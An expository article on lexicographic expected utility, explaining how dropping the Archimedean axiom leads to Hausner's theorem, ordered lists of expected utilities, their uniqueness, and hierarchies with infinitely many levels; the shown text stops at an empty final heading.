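# Lexicographic expected utility and lexicographic probabilities

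## What does the Archimedean axiom say, and which preferences break it?

Lexicographic expected utility is a theory of choice under risk that values each option by a list of numbers rather than a single number. An agent compares two options on the first number and moves to each later number only if all the earlier ones tie, as a dictionary orders words. The theory is a variant of standard expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived from axioms in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). The two theories differ on one axiom, the Archimedean axiom, also known as continuity, which rules out one outcome being infinitely better or worse than another. An agent who breaks it can give one aim strict priority over another, so that even the smallest gain on the higher aim outweighs any loss on the lower one. In a companion theory, each outcome has a single utility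 number, but the agent holds an ordered list of probability distributions and uses the later ones only to break ties.

### The four axioms and the standard theorem

The objects of choice are lotteries, that is, probability distributions over outcomes. A sure outcome counts as a lottery too, with all its probability in one place. For lotteries p and r and a number α between 0 and 1, the mixture αp + (1 − α)r is the lottery in which a biased coin picks p with probability α and r otherwise. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's own statement of their axioms was terse and confused many readers, and Fishburn (1988), in *Nonlinear Preference and Utility Theory*, works with a later version due to Jensen. In substance it comes to four conditions, for all lotteries p, q and r:

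1. Completeness: the agent prefers p to q, or prefers q to p, or is indifferent between them.
2. Transitivity: if p is at least as good as q, and q at least as good as r, then p is at least as good as r.
3. Independence: mixing p and q with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking (including indifference) unchanged.
4. The Archimedean axiom: if p is better than q and q better than r, then some mixture of p and r is better than q and some other mixture of p and r is worse than q. Both mixtures must give p and r some probability each.

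The usual defence of independence treats a mixture as a two-stage lottery. Whichever option the agent picks, the first stage leads to r with probability 1 − α, so only the other branch, which gives p under one option and q under the other, should matter. Fishburn derives the indifference clause from the strict-preference clause, but the derivation uses the fourth axiom, so a theory that drops that axiom has to assume the indifference clause.

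By the standard theorem, the four axioms hold if and only if there is a real-valued function u on lotteries such that p is better than q exactly when u(p) > u(q), and u is linear: u(αp + (1 − α)q) = αu(p) + (1 − α)u(q). A lottery over finitely many outcomes is a repeated mixture of sure ones, so linearity makes u(p) the expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility times its probability. The function is unique up to positive affine transformations, meaning that any other function with both properties has the form au + b, with a > 0. The zero point and the unit are therefore arbitrary, as with temperature scales, but ratios between differences in utility are not.

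The proof uses the Archimedean axiom to assign utilities to lotteries. If lottery p is better than lottery q, the proof gives them utilities 1 and 0. The utility of a lottery r that lies between them is the weight f at which the agent is indifferent between r and the mixture fp + (1 − f)q. For example, if someone is indifferent between $40 for certain and an even chance of $100 or nothing, then $40 lies halfway in utility between $0 and $100. Independence ensures that there is at most one such weight, because more weight on the better lottery always makes a better mixture, and the Archimedean axiom ensures that there is at least one. *An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty* (Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel, 1989) states the axiom in this form, as the existence of a mixture of p and q exactly as good as r.

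### An agent who will not risk death for a dollar

Suppose an agent faces three possible outcomes: death, no change and gaining one dollar. The agent prefers the dollar to no change and no change to death, but will not accept any added chance of death, however small, to get the dollar. Between lotteries with the same chance of death, the agent chooses the one with the better chance of the dollar. The example is close to one of Fishburn's, in which the outcomes are winning $2, winning $1 and execution.

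Two numbers describe any lottery over these outcomes: the probability of survival, s, and the probability of getting the dollar, m. The probability of nothing is s − m. The agent ranks the pairs (s, m) by a lexicographic order. In general, a vector (x₁, …, xₙ) is lexicographically greater than (y₁, …, yₙ) if the two differ and x has the larger entry at the first place where they differ. Another Fishburn paper, *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* (1971), gives an equivalent definition that makes the priority of earlier places clear: x is greater than y if the two differ and every place where x has the smaller entry comes after a place where x has the larger one. Each place is called a level, so survival is level 1 and the dollar is level 2. The agent therefore prefers (0.9, 0) to (0.8999, 0.8999), although the second lottery offers a very good chance of the dollar and the first offers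 none.

This agent's preferences are complete, because two pairs either differ at level 1, tie there and differ at level 2, or are the same lottery. They are also transitive. If p beats q and q beats r, the chance of survival cannot rise from p to q or from q to r. If it falls at either step, p beats r at level 1. If it stays constant, the chance of the dollar must fall at both steps, so p beats r at level 2. The preferences also satisfy independence. When p and q are each mixed with r, with weight 1 − α on r, the contributions of r cancel in the difference between the mixtures, leaving α times the original difference at each level. Since α is positive, each difference keeps its sign and ties remain ties, so the ranking is unchanged.

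The Archimedean axiom fails for someone who ranks options first by the probability of survival and uses the probability of getting a dollar only to break ties. Written as pairs of these probabilities, getting the dollar for certain is (1, 1), getting nothing is (1, 0) and death is (0, 0). A mixture that gives the dollar with probability α and death otherwise is (α, α). For every α below 1, this mixture has a lower survival probability than getting nothing, so it is worse. The axiom requires at least one such mixture to be better than getting nothing, and none is. The axiom's other requirement, that at least one mixture be worse than getting nothing, is met. The axiom is also called continuity, and this preference jumps at α = 1. The mixture is worse than getting nothing even at α = 0.9999 but better at α = 1, and there is no α at which the two are equally good.

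Such preferences also arise in less artificial settings. Blume and colleagues borrow an example from the economist John Chipman, in which an investor first minimizes the probability of ruin and then maximizes expected wealth among portfolios equally likely to end in ruin. A second investor maximizes the probability of reaching a target level of wealth and uses expected utility to break ties. More generally, they point out that a lexicographic order can represent any preference that depends on whether an option meets a constraint.

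### Why no single number can represent this agent

Utilities of 0 for death, 1 for getting nothing and 2 for getting the dollar rank the three outcomes correctly. The difficulty is in using expected utility to rank lotteries over them. With these numbers, an expected-utility maximizer would accept any risk of death below one half to get the dollar. Raising the utility of getting nothing to 1.999 lowers that threshold to one in two thousand, and raising it further lowers the threshold further, but some risk remains acceptable as long as getting nothing has a lower utility than getting the dollar. If the two utilities were equal, the agent would no longer prefer the dollar to nothing.

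No real-valued function can represent these preferences, even one that is not an expectation. Suppose that a function U gave better lotteries higher values. For each survival probability s above zero, compare the lottery (s, 0), in which the agent survives with probability s and gets nothing, with (s, s), in which the agent survives with probability s and gets the dollar. The agent prefers the second, so U(s, 0) is less than U(s, s), and the interval between these values has positive length. For any higher survival probability t, the agent prefers (t, 0) to (s, s), so U(t, 0) is greater than U(s, s), and the whole interval for t lies above the interval for s. The intervals for different survival probabilities therefore never overlap. Each interval contains a rational number, so there would have to be a different rational number for every probability between 0 and 1, which is impossible because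 the rationals are countable and these probabilities are not.

The argument never assumes that U is linear or continuous, so it rules out every scalar utility. It does assume that probabilities form a continuum. If probabilities had to be rational, the set of lotteries would be countable, and a real-valued function can represent any ranking of a countable set, though here that function would still not be an expectation. In either case the obstacle comes from risk. Stefánsson similarly observes in *Continuity and Catastrophic Risk* that someone may maximize a continuous quantity, such as lifetime income, when outcomes are certain and still violate the Archimedean axiom when choosing between lotteries.

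### Is the axiom a requirement of rationality?

Decision theorists have long treated the Archimedean axiom differently from the other axioms. Fishburn calls it "more a concession to our system of real numbers" than to any intuitive idea of rationality, and reports that many normative theorists see it as a technical convenience. Blume and colleagues attribute a similar criticism to the economist Marcel Richter, and add that the axiom has a "somewhat unpleasant existential nature" because it asserts that a suitable probability exists without specifying which. An agent who turns down the dollar at a one-in-a-billion risk of death has not necessarily violated the axiom, since one in a trillion might be acceptable, and no finite series of refusals would establish a violation. It is therefore hard to see what experiment could detect one, so Fishburn's remark that there is almost no experimental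 evidence of violations should carry less weight. The LessWrong post *VNM expected utility theory* points out that, under the axiom, anyone who prefers green socks to red ones must be willing to give up some small probability of immortality to get the green pair. Its author does not think that rationality demands this.

According to Fishburn, the Archimedean axiom, unlike transitivity and independence, can be dropped without losing the notion of expected utility, which then uses vectors in place of numbers. There is also no equally clean argument that people who violate the axiom will suffer for it. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) defends compelling exploitation arguments for the other axioms, but for continuity he defends only one that is "almost" of that kind.

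Defenders of the axiom appeal to how people behave. Stefánsson describes someone who has crossed a street, notices a dropped £5 note on the other side and goes back for it. The gain is trivial, and a car might kill the person on the way. If ordinary people readily take that trade, then death is not infinitely worse for them than losing £5, and the agent in the running example seems unrealistic. This seems right as a description of most people, and it is awkward for critics of the axiom, because their stock example is risking death for a trivial gain. But it is a weaker argument about rationality. Stefánsson, following Arrhenius and Rabinowicz, replies that refusing such risks may still be rational even if some people take them, and adds that the person fetching the note may not even think of the danger. The axiom also covers every triple of outcomes, so a critic needs only one convincing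 exception, which need not involve death. One candidate is risking an existential catastrophe to give one person in an already splendid world an extra minute of happy life. Another is Fishburn's choice between $10,000,000 for certain and a gamble that pays $10,000,020 if a fair coin lands heads before the nth toss and nothing otherwise. When n is 31, the chance of winning nothing is about one in a billion, and a person who would still take the sure sum however large n becomes violates the axiom.

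A case due to the philosopher Larry Temkin raises a more serious difficulty for income examples of this kind. *Value and Unacceptable Risk* (Arrhenius and Rabinowicz 2005) presents it as a series of possible annual incomes, running from just over a million dollars down to zero in one-dollar steps. It seems natural to judge that a small risk of losing one dollar is worth taking for a large enough chance of gaining one, but that no chance of gaining one more dollar is worth any risk of losing everything.

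Stefánsson shows that it is hard to hold both judgements. By the first, the second-highest income is exactly as good as some lottery between the highest income and the third-highest. If the bad prize in that lottery is made one dollar worse, it is hard to deny that some increase in the probability of the good prize, short of certainty, would compensate, since the loss is tiny and probabilities can be adjusted by arbitrarily small amounts. After about a million such substitutions, the bad prize is an income of zero, while the probability of the good prize is still below one. If indifference is transitive, the second-highest income is then exactly as good as a gamble that either adds one dollar or takes away everything, which contradicts the second judgement. Earlier versions of this argument relied on independence, but Stefánsson's does not, so rejecting independence does not avoid the conflict.

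One way to resist the argument is to deny that the trade-off works at every step. If some outcomes are catastrophic, compensation may fail at the threshold where they begin, and Stefánsson proves that the chain then stops short of the worst outcome. This seems implausible for income, because a single dollar a year would have to separate the catastrophic from the merely bad, although Stefánsson allows the boundary to be fuzzy. A threshold is easier to believe in for death, and with only three outcomes there is no series of small steps. The agent in the running example could therefore accept the whole argument and still decline the dollar. But Stefánsson finds it too extreme to reject every risk of catastrophe however large the possible gain, and explores a weaker condition under which a big enough improvement justifies some risk. An agent who refuses to risk death for a dollar need not refuse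 the same risk for something far greater.

Fishburn, as well as Blume and colleagues, trace the idea of lexicographic utility to a remark by von Neumann and Morgenstern on page 631 of the 1953 edition of their book. The mathematician Melvin Hausner worked the idea out in full in 1954. He dropped the Archimedean axiom, kept the others, and proved that lotteries then correspond to lexicographically ordered vectors.

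## What represents preferences over lotteries once the axiom is dropped?

Hausner's answer appeared in *Decision Processes* (1954), a collection of papers from a University of Michigan seminar. Suppes (1955), in a review of *Decision Processes*, thought the collection uneven but counted Hausner's paper among those with definitive results. The theorem covers more general objects than lotteries, but the version for a finite number n of outcomes is the easiest to follow, and Blume and colleagues state it in roughly this form. Preferences over lotteries satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence if and only if there are linear functions u₁, …, u_K, with K no greater than n − 1, such that p is at least as good as q exactly when

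(u₁(p), …, u_K(p)) ≥_L (u₁(q), …, u_K(q)).

The symbol ≥_L means "lexicographically greater than or equal to". Since each function is linear, each entry is an ordinary expected utility. The agent therefore compares lotteries by up to n − 1 expected utilities, taken in a fixed order, whereas standard theory needs only one.

One direction of the theorem is easy, because the check that the death-and-dollar preferences satisfy the three axioms works for any number of levels. The other direction has more content, because it shows that an agent who keeps the three axioms and gives up the Archimedean one can only have lexicographic preferences. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) states that any utility in this framework that does not reduce to a scalar must have a lexicographic form.

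Blume and colleagues cite Chipman's result that every complete and transitive preference, on any set, can be represented by a lexicographic order on sequences of real numbers, though the sequences may have to be infinitely long. The result does not require independence. Adding independence makes each number an expected utility, and having finitely many outcomes keeps the sequences finite.

The bound implies that with two outcomes there is at most one level, so an agent who satisfies the three axioms also satisfies the Archimedean axiom. A violation needs at least three outcomes, and with three there are at most two levels. Some agents need all n − 1 levels, such as one who minimizes the probability of the worst outcome, breaks ties by minimizing the probability of the second worst, and continues up the list. An ordinary expected-utility maximizer needs only one level, however many outcomes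 there are. If there are infinitely many outcomes, the list of levels may have to be infinite.

### Finding the levels one at a time

Hausner embedded the lotteries in an ordered vector space. *Lexicographic Quasilinear Utility* (Nakamura, 2000) calls this method nonconstructive because in general it gives no information about how many levels there are. Blume and colleagues sketch another proof, which Fishburn and Roger Myerson also used. It finds the levels in order of priority and shows where the lexicographic order comes from.

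The proof treats a lottery over n outcomes as a point in n − 1 dimensions, whose coordinates are the probabilities of the first n − 1 outcomes. These determine the last probability because all n sum to 1. The difference p − q between two lotteries is an arrow from q to p.

Independence implies that the preference between p and q depends only on the direction of the arrow p − q. Suppose that p − q = λ(s − t) for some positive number λ, and that the agent prefers s to t. Then p + λt = q + λs. Dividing by 1 + λ turns each side into a lottery, so a mixture of p and t is the same lottery as a mixture of q and s in the same proportion. By independence, this lottery is better than the same mixture with t in place of s. So p mixed with t is better than q mixed with t, and by independence and completeness, p must be better than q. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2017), in *Representation of strongly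 independent preorders by vector-valued functions*, prove more generally that a preference that satisfies independence corresponds to exactly one ordering of differences.

Let H be the set of all positive multiples of differences p − q where the agent prefers p to q. The sum of two members of H is also in H. If p is better than q and s is better than t, then an even mixture of p and s is better than an even mixture of q and s, which is better than an even mixture of q and t. By transitivity, the first mixture is better than the last, and the difference between them is half the sum of p − q and s − t. Because H is closed under addition and multiplication by positive numbers, it is a convex cone, which is shaped like a wedge with its tip at the origin. The origin is not in H, because no lottery is better than itself.

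The rest of the proof repeats one operation.

1. Find a hyperplane through the origin that supports H, meaning that no member of H lies on its far side and at least one lies strictly on its near side. In a space of finite dimension, the separating hyperplane theorem guarantees that one exists. Let v₁ be a vector perpendicular to the hyperplane that points to the near side. The product v₁ · a is then zero or positive for every a in H, and positive for at least one.
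2. Keep only the members of H that lie in the hyperplane, and call this set H₁. It contains the agent's preferences between lotteries that v₁ does not distinguish.
3. If H₁ is empty, stop. Otherwise H₁ is again a convex cone without the origin, so find a vector v₂ that supports it in the same way, keep the members of H₁ for which v₂ · a = 0, and continue.

Each perpendicular vector gives one level of utility. The entries of v₁ are the level-1 utilities of the first n − 1 outcomes, and the last outcome has utility zero, so v₁ · p is an expected utility. The entries of v₂ are the level-2 utilities, and so on.

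Each step removes at least one direction with a strictly positive product from the cone. What remains lies in a hyperplane that did not contain the whole previous cone, so its dimension is lower. The first cone has at most n − 1 dimensions, so the process ends after at most n − 1 steps. At that point, whenever p is preferred to q, the first nonzero product v_k · (p − q) is positive.

It remains to show that two lotteries tie at every level if the agent is indifferent between them. Let d be the difference between two such lotteries, and let a be a member of H. For any real number t, a + td is also in H, because replacing a lottery with an indifferent one cannot cancel a strict preference. If v₁ · d were not zero, some t would make v₁ · (a + td) negative, which is impossible for a member of H. So v₁ · d is zero, and the same argument works at each later level. Now suppose the first nonzero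 product for p − q is positive. Indifference would make every product zero, and a preference for q would make the first nonzero product negative, so by completeness the agent prefers p to q.

In the death-and-dollar example, let the coordinates be the probability of the dollar and the probability of nothing. A change (x, y) in these probabilities raises the chance of survival by x + y. The cone H therefore contains every change with x + y > 0, and also those with x + y = 0 and x > 0, which move probability from nothing to the dollar. H is an open half-plane together with half of its boundary line. Its only supporting line is x + y = 0, so v₁ = (1, 1) up to its length, which gives utility 1 to the dollar, 1 to nothing and 0 to death. The set H₁ is the half-line of changes (x, −x) with x > 0, and v₂ = (1, 0) supports it, giving utility 1 to the dollar and 0 to the other two outcomes. No further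 level is needed. Together, the two levels assign (0, 0) to death, (1, 0) to nothing and (1, 1) to the dollar.

If an agent satisfies the Archimedean axiom and prefers some lottery to another, H is an open half-space. The supporting hyperplane then contains no preferences, so the process stops after one step.

*A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* stays closer to choices the agent might make. It derives the levels from preference intervals, each consisting of all the lotteries ranked between two given ones, and Nakamura builds on the same idea. If x is better than z and z is better than y, there is still exactly one weight λ such that mixtures of x and y with more than λ on x are better than z and mixtures with less are worse. However, the agent may not be indifferent between z and the mixture at λ itself. Using λ as the utility of z gives a linear function on the interval. This function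 never reverses a preference, but it may assign the same value to lotteries the agent ranks differently. Between the dollar and death, the threshold for getting nothing is 1, so getting nothing and getting the dollar have the same utility, as they do at level 1. On the narrower interval between the dollar and nothing, where death has no probability, the threshold for each lottery is its chance of the dollar, which is its utility at level 2.

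### What the numbers mean

The proof left no choice about v₁ except its length, but v₂ could have been any vector that has a positive product with (1, −1), such as (0, −1) or (5, 4). All of these equal a positive multiple of (1, 0) plus some multiple of v₁. The uniqueness part of Hausner's theorem generalizes this. In the notation of Shakerinava and colleagues, a utility vector u represents the same preferences as Au + b, where b is any vector and A is any lower triangular matrix with positive numbers on its diagonal. With two levels, this means

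u₁′ = a₁₁u₁ + b₁

u₂′ = a₂₁u₁ + a₂₂u₂ + b₂,

where a₁₁ and a₂₂ are positive and a₂₁ can be any real number. Level 1 has the same freedom as a standard utility function, a change of zero point and unit. Level 2 has that freedom and one more, since any multiple of level 1 may be added to it. The addition is harmless because the agent consults level 2 only when two lotteries tie at level 1, and then the added amount is the same for both.

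For three lotteries over death, nothing and the dollar, the transformation u₁′ = 3u₁ + 1 and u₂′ = 20u₁ + 2u₂ − 10 turns the vector for death into (1, −10), the vector for nothing into (4, 10) and the vector for the dollar into (4, 12).

| Lottery | Death | Nothing | Dollar | Original vector | New vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | (0.9, 0.3) | (3.7, 8.6) |
| q | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | (0.9, 0.7) | (3.7, 9.4) |
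| r | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | (0.8, 0.8) | (3.4, 7.6) |

Under the original vectors, p and q tie at level 1 and both beat r there, and q beats p at level 2. The ranking is q, then p, then r, and the new vectors give the same ranking. But r has the highest level-2 number originally, at 0.8, and the lowest after the transformation, at 7.6. Because q and r differ at level 1, the order of their level-2 numbers reflects only the choice of a₂₁, so there is no fact about whether r is better or worse than q "at level 2". The order of p and q at level 2 never changes, because they tie at level 1.

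The matrix must have zeros above the diagonal, since otherwise level-2 utilities would enter the level-1 values. Replacing u₁ by u₁ + 2u₂, for example, would give r a level-1 value of 2.4 and q a value of 2.3, which reverses the agent's preference.

The same freedom makes one of the utilities arbitrary in Blume and colleagues' version of the investor who avoids ruin. They give ruin a level-1 utility of 0 and every other outcome a level-1 utility of 1. At level 2, ruin has utility −1 and the other outcomes have utilities 2, 3 and so on, according to wealth. Replacing the −1 with minus a million, or plus a million, would leave every preference unchanged, because the investor compares expected wealth only between portfolios with the same probability of ruin, and ruin contributes the same amount to both. The −1 therefore doesn't measure how bad ruin is in money terms, and the level-2 utilities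 can't be used to work out how much wealth this investor would trade for safety. The units of the two levels can also change independently, so there is no exchange rate between them, and a sum such as u₁ + u₂ has no meaning in terms of the agent's preferences.

At level 1, ratios of utility differences are meaningful, as in the standard theory. At level 2, they are meaningful for pairs of lotteries that tie at level 1, because the a₂₁ term cancels within each pair and the factor a₂₂ cancels in the ratio. Preferences also determine the order of priority, and McCarthy and colleagues give a test for it that doesn't use utilities. Suppose x is better than y and s is better than t. The second improvement is infinitesimal relative to the first if, for every ε with 0 < ε ≤ 1, the mixture εx + (1 − ε)t is better than εy + (1 − ε)s. Even a tiny chance of getting x rather than y then outweighs an almost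 certain chance of getting s rather than t. If x is nothing, y is death, s is the dollar and t is nothing, the first mixture is nothing for certain and the second is death with probability ε and the dollar otherwise. The agent in the example prefers the first for every such ε.

McCarthy and colleagues state the uniqueness result for minimal representations, from which no level can be removed without changing the ranking. Short statements of the result tend to omit this condition, but it is necessary. For example, the vectors (s, s, m) and (s, m, m), where s is the probability of survival and m the probability of the dollar, rank lotteries identically, but no lower triangular matrix turns the first into the second, since no multiple of s equals m.

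The result also compares only linear utilities, and an agent's tie-breaking rule may be described in terms that are not linear. Nakamura's example is an investor who prefers the higher expected return and, between gambles with equal expected returns, the one with the smaller variance. Variance is not an expected utility, because two different sure amounts each have zero variance but a coin flip between them does not. Hausner's theorem still applies to this investor. Variance is the expected square of the return minus the square of the expected return, and the subtracted term is the same for any two gambles that tie at level 1. Breaking ties in favor of the lower expected square therefore gives the same choices, so level 2 can be the expected value of −x², where x is the return.

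### Why independence must cover indifference

The proof uses the strict-preference clause of the independence axiom to show that H is a cone, and the indifference clause to show that indifferent lotteries tie at every level. Without the Archimedean axiom, the indifference clause no longer follows from the strict-preference clause, as a small example shows.

Suppose a patient faces three outcomes: a cure, death at home and death in hospital. The patient first maximizes the probability of a cure. Between lotteries with the same positive chance of a cure, the patient prefers the one with the higher probability of death at home. If there is no chance of a cure, the patient does not care where death happens. These preferences are complete and transitive, and they satisfy the clause about strict preference. If one lottery is better because it offers a higher chance of a cure, it still does after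 both are mixed with a third lottery in the same proportions. If it is better because of the place of death, both lotteries offer the same positive chance of a cure. The mixtures then do too, and the one containing the better lottery still has the higher probability of death at home.

The clause about indifference fails because the patient is indifferent between certain death at home and certain death in hospital, but strictly prefers the mixture with death at home when each is mixed with a one-percent chance of a cure. No list of linear utilities can represent these preferences. Indifference would require the two kinds of death to have the same vector of utilities, and linearity would then give the two mixtures the same vector.

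Many authors combine the two clauses by defining independence to mean that p is at least as good as q if and only if p mixed with r is at least as good as q mixed with r in the same proportion. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, call this strong independence. Applying it to p and q in both orders gives the clause about indifference. It also gives the clause about strict preference when preferences are complete, since "not at least as good" then means "strictly worse". Shakerinava and colleagues compare strong independence to a cancellation law in algebra, because it allows us to drop the common part of two mixtures.

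### Mixture spaces and mixture sets

Hausner assumed only that the objects of choice could be mixed, not that they were lotteries. Israel Herstein and John Milnor took the same approach in 1953, with weaker assumptions about mixing, when they proved the general form of the standard theorem. If xλy is the mixture of x and y with weight λ on x, their "mixture set" has three conditions: x1y is x; xλy is the same as y(1 − λ)x; and mixing xλy with y, with weight μ on xλy, gives x(λμ)y. Blume and colleagues point out in a footnote that these conditions suffice for the Archimedean theory, but that the lexicographic theory needs a further condition, which makes the set a "mixture space".

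The further condition is associativity, which means that the order of mixing three objects makes no difference as long as their final weights are the same. *A note on mixture sets in decision theory* (Mongin 2001) interprets it as the full principle of reducing compound lotteries. For example, one compound lottery gives $3 with probability 1/4 and otherwise a second-stage lottery with a one-third chance of $1 and a two-thirds chance of $2. Another is the same except that the $1 and the $3 are swapped. Both give $1, $2 and $3 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, but Herstein and Milnor's three conditions allow them to be distinct objects.

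With the Archimedean axiom, this gap is harmless. The theorem gives a single linear function that assigns both compound lotteries the same number, so the agent must be indifferent between them. Without the axiom, the agent can use the order of mixing to break ties. For an artificial example, let the options be pairs (a, s) with a between 0 and 2, ranked lexicographically. Mix two options with the same a in the usual way. If their a's differ, average the a's as usual, but find s on the curve s = c + ka² through both options instead of on a straight line. The three conditions for a mixture set hold. Independence also holds, because two different curves that start from a common option never meet again, so the higher one stays higher. Now mix (0, 1), (1, 0) and (2, 0) in equal parts. Combining the first two before adding the third gives (1, 0.6), while combining the last two before adding the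 first gives about (1, 0.56). The agent strictly prefers the former, although any linear utilities would give both results the same vector. Hausner's representation therefore does not exist here, even though completeness, transitivity and independence all hold.

Authors disagree about how many conditions separate the two structures. Mongin counts two, associativity and cancellation. Under cancellation, mixing different objects with the same third object, in the same proportion, never gives the same result. Hausner's list, as McCarthy and colleagues (2021) report it, includes cancellation, while Nakamura's definition of a mixture space leaves it out. Mongin asks when a set of objects is equivalent to a convex set in a vector space, which requires both conditions. For representing preferences, associativity is enough. If the agent prefers x to y, independence makes x mixed with z better than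 y mixed with z, so the two mixtures cannot be the same object. Cancellation can therefore fail only between objects that the agent regards as equally good, and these receive the same utility vector anyway.

Ordinary lotteries satisfy these conditions, since mixing them means averaging their probabilities. The conditions matter to anyone applying the theorem to other objects, because mixing in the everyday sense need not satisfy them. Mongin reports a case in which two different gasolines, each with an octane number of 100, blend into one with an octane number of 105.

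## How many levels can there be?

With n outcomes, an agent who satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence needs at most n − 1 levels. Chipman's 1960 theorem covers complete and transitive rankings of any set, but the sequences of numbers it uses may be transfinite. A transfinite sequence can continue past entries 1, 2, 3 and so on with an entry that comes after all of these, then another after that. Any nonempty collection of its places has a first member, so two different sequences always have a first place where they differ.

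### What Chipman's theorem gives without risk

For each item x in the ranking, the proof uses the set of all items at least as good as x. These sets form a list, transfinite if necessary. Each item then gets a sequence of ones and zeros, with a 1 at every place where the listed set contains the item. If x is better than y, then by transitivity every set that contains y also contains x, so x has a 1 wherever y does. The set of items at least as good as x contains x but not y, so the sequences differ, and x has the 1 at every place where they do. For death, nothing and the dollar, one such list gives the sequences 100, 110 and 111. McCarthy and colleagues extend the proof to incomplete rankings.

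These sequences contain no more information than the ranking itself. The sets can be listed in any order, so an earlier place has no meaningful priority over a later one. The entries don't help with risk either. When the agent who will not risk death for a dollar ranks lotteries, the construction needs uncountably many places, one for every possible pair of probabilities, although two expected utilities are enough.

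McCarthy and colleagues point out that Chipman's construction makes preferences lexicographic without assuming independence. Independence makes the entries expected utilities, whose order reflects which aims have priority.

### A ranking that needs infinitely many levels

Suppose the outcomes are the whole numbers 0, 1, 2, …. An agent compares two lotteries by finding the smallest outcome whose probability differs between them, and prefers the lottery that gives that outcome the higher probability. The agent cares most about the chance of outcome 0, then about the chance of outcome 1, and so on without end.

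The ranking satisfies all three axioms. It is complete because any two different lotteries have a smallest outcome at which their probabilities differ. Transitivity and independence hold for the same reasons as for the death-and-dollar agent. If p ranks above q and q above r, then at the first outcome where the three probabilities are not all equal, p's is higher than r's, so p ranks above r. Mixing two lotteries with a third never changes the sign of the difference between their probabilities, so it preserves their order. The agent is indifferent only between identical lotteries, whose mixtures with a third are also identical.

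No finite number of levels can represent this agent's preferences. For any outcome k and any positive ε, the agent prefers a lottery that gives k with probability ε and k + 2 otherwise to getting k + 1 for certain, because only the lottery gives k any chance. Suppose that some list of linear utilities represents these preferences, and let L(k) be the first level at which k and k + 1 have different utilities. If L(k) came after L(k + 1), the lottery would have a lower utility than k + 1 at level L(k + 1) and tie with it at every earlier level, so it would be worse. If the two levels were the same, the gain from getting k instead of k + 1 and the loss from getting k + 2 instead of k + 1 would both be positive real numbers, and a small enough ε would make the loss outweigh the gain. So L(k) comes before L(k + 1) for every k, and the list must have infinitely many levels. An infinite list works,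 with p(0) at level 1, p(1) at level 2 and so on.

A finite number of levels can be enough even when there are infinitely many outcomes. For example, an investor who ranks investments by expected return and breaks ties by variance needs only two levels, even with infinitely many possible returns.

The number of levels is also a fact about the agent's preferences, even though the utilities at each level are partly arbitrary. Two improvements are comparable if neither is infinitesimal relative to the other, according to the mixture test that McCarthy and colleagues propose. Comparable improvements form classes, and one class has priority over another when its improvements are infinitely more important. McCarthy and colleagues prove that these classes match the levels of every minimal representation one to one and in the same order. They also prove that any ordered collection can be the levels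 of some agent's preferences.

### Fishburn's interval classes

*A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* derives the hierarchy from preference intervals, using the threshold weights on each interval as utilities. Fishburn counts two intervals as comparable in size, and puts them in the same class, if each has end points with different utilities on the smallest interval containing both. If the end points of one have equal utilities there, that interval is too small to make a difference in utility. Nakamura reports that this sorts the intervals into separate classes, and that there is only one class exactly when the Archimedean axiom holds.

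For the death-and-dollar agent, all intervals whose end points differ in the chance of survival form one class, which covers every lottery. An interval whose end points have the same chance of survival, say 0.9, falls in another class, which covers only lotteries with that chance. Intervals at 0.9 and intervals at 0.8 are in different classes because both kinds are negligible relative to any interval wide enough to contain both. Fishburn proved that the lotteries covered by one class either include all those covered by another, lie entirely within them, or have none in common with them. The number of levels depends on how deeply the classes are nested, and the longest nested chain here has two members. The agent therefore has only two levels, even though it has uncountably many classes.

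Fishburn's extra axiom limits the length of such chains to a finite number n. With this limit, n linear utilities represent the preferences, however many outcomes there are.

Nakamura objects that the axiom concerns constructed classes and not preferences directly, and replaces it with a condition on n + 2 lotteries, x₁, x₂, …, x_{n+2}, ranked from best to worst. Suppose that for each k from 1 to n − 1, every mixture of x_k and x_{k+2} is better than x_{k+1}, however small the chance of x_k. Then some mixture of x_n and x_{n+2} must be worse than x_{n+1}. For n = 1, the condition has no premise and is half of the Archimedean axiom, which under independence implies the other half. For larger n, it limits how many times in a row an arbitrarily small chance of something better can be decisive. In the whole-number example, such a chance is decisive at every step, so the sure outcomes 0, 1, …,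 n + 1 violate the condition for every n.

It is hard to find a normative argument for limiting the number of levels at all, let alone for any particular limit. Someone who rejects the Archimedean axiom because it is only a mathematical convenience has much the same reason to reject such a limit.

### Hierarchies with no top level

Lotteries over whole numbers can also be ranked by comparing them at the largest outcome whose probability differs, provided each lottery has only finitely many possible outcomes. Completeness, transitivity and independence hold for the same reasons as before. Under this ranking, any positive chance of k + 2, and k otherwise, is better than k + 1 for certain. No outcome has first priority, because there is always a larger one.

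The method of finding levels one at a time, starting from the top, fails at the first step here. Suppose a linear utility u never reverses the agent's preferences. Then εu(k + 2) + (1 − ε)u(k) is at least u(k + 1) for every positive ε, and letting ε shrink towards zero shows that u(k) is at least u(k + 1). Since the agent prefers k + 1 to k, u(k + 1) is also at least u(k), so the two are equal. This holds for every k, so u is constant and cannot serve as a top level.

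Hausner and Wendel's *Ordered vector spaces* (1952) covers cases like this. An ordered vector space is a vector space with a complete order in which comparisons stay the same when the same vector is added to both sides or both sides are multiplied by a positive number. The differences between lotteries form one if differences between equally good lotteries count as zero. Hausner and Wendel proved that every ordered vector space matches a set of lexicographically ordered lists of real numbers. The levels can form any ordered collection, even one with no first member, but the places where a list has nonzero entries must be well-ordered, meaning that every nonempty group of them has a first member. Two different lists therefore always differ at some first place. In the mirror example, each list can have only finitely many nonzero entries.

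Pedersen and Alexander (2025), in *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory*, compare the proof to that of the Hahn-Banach theorem, a standard result about extending linear functions. The proof extends a representation by one vector at a time and then covers the whole space using Zorn's lemma, a form of the axiom of choice, which makes the method nonconstructive.

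### Lotteries with countably many outcomes

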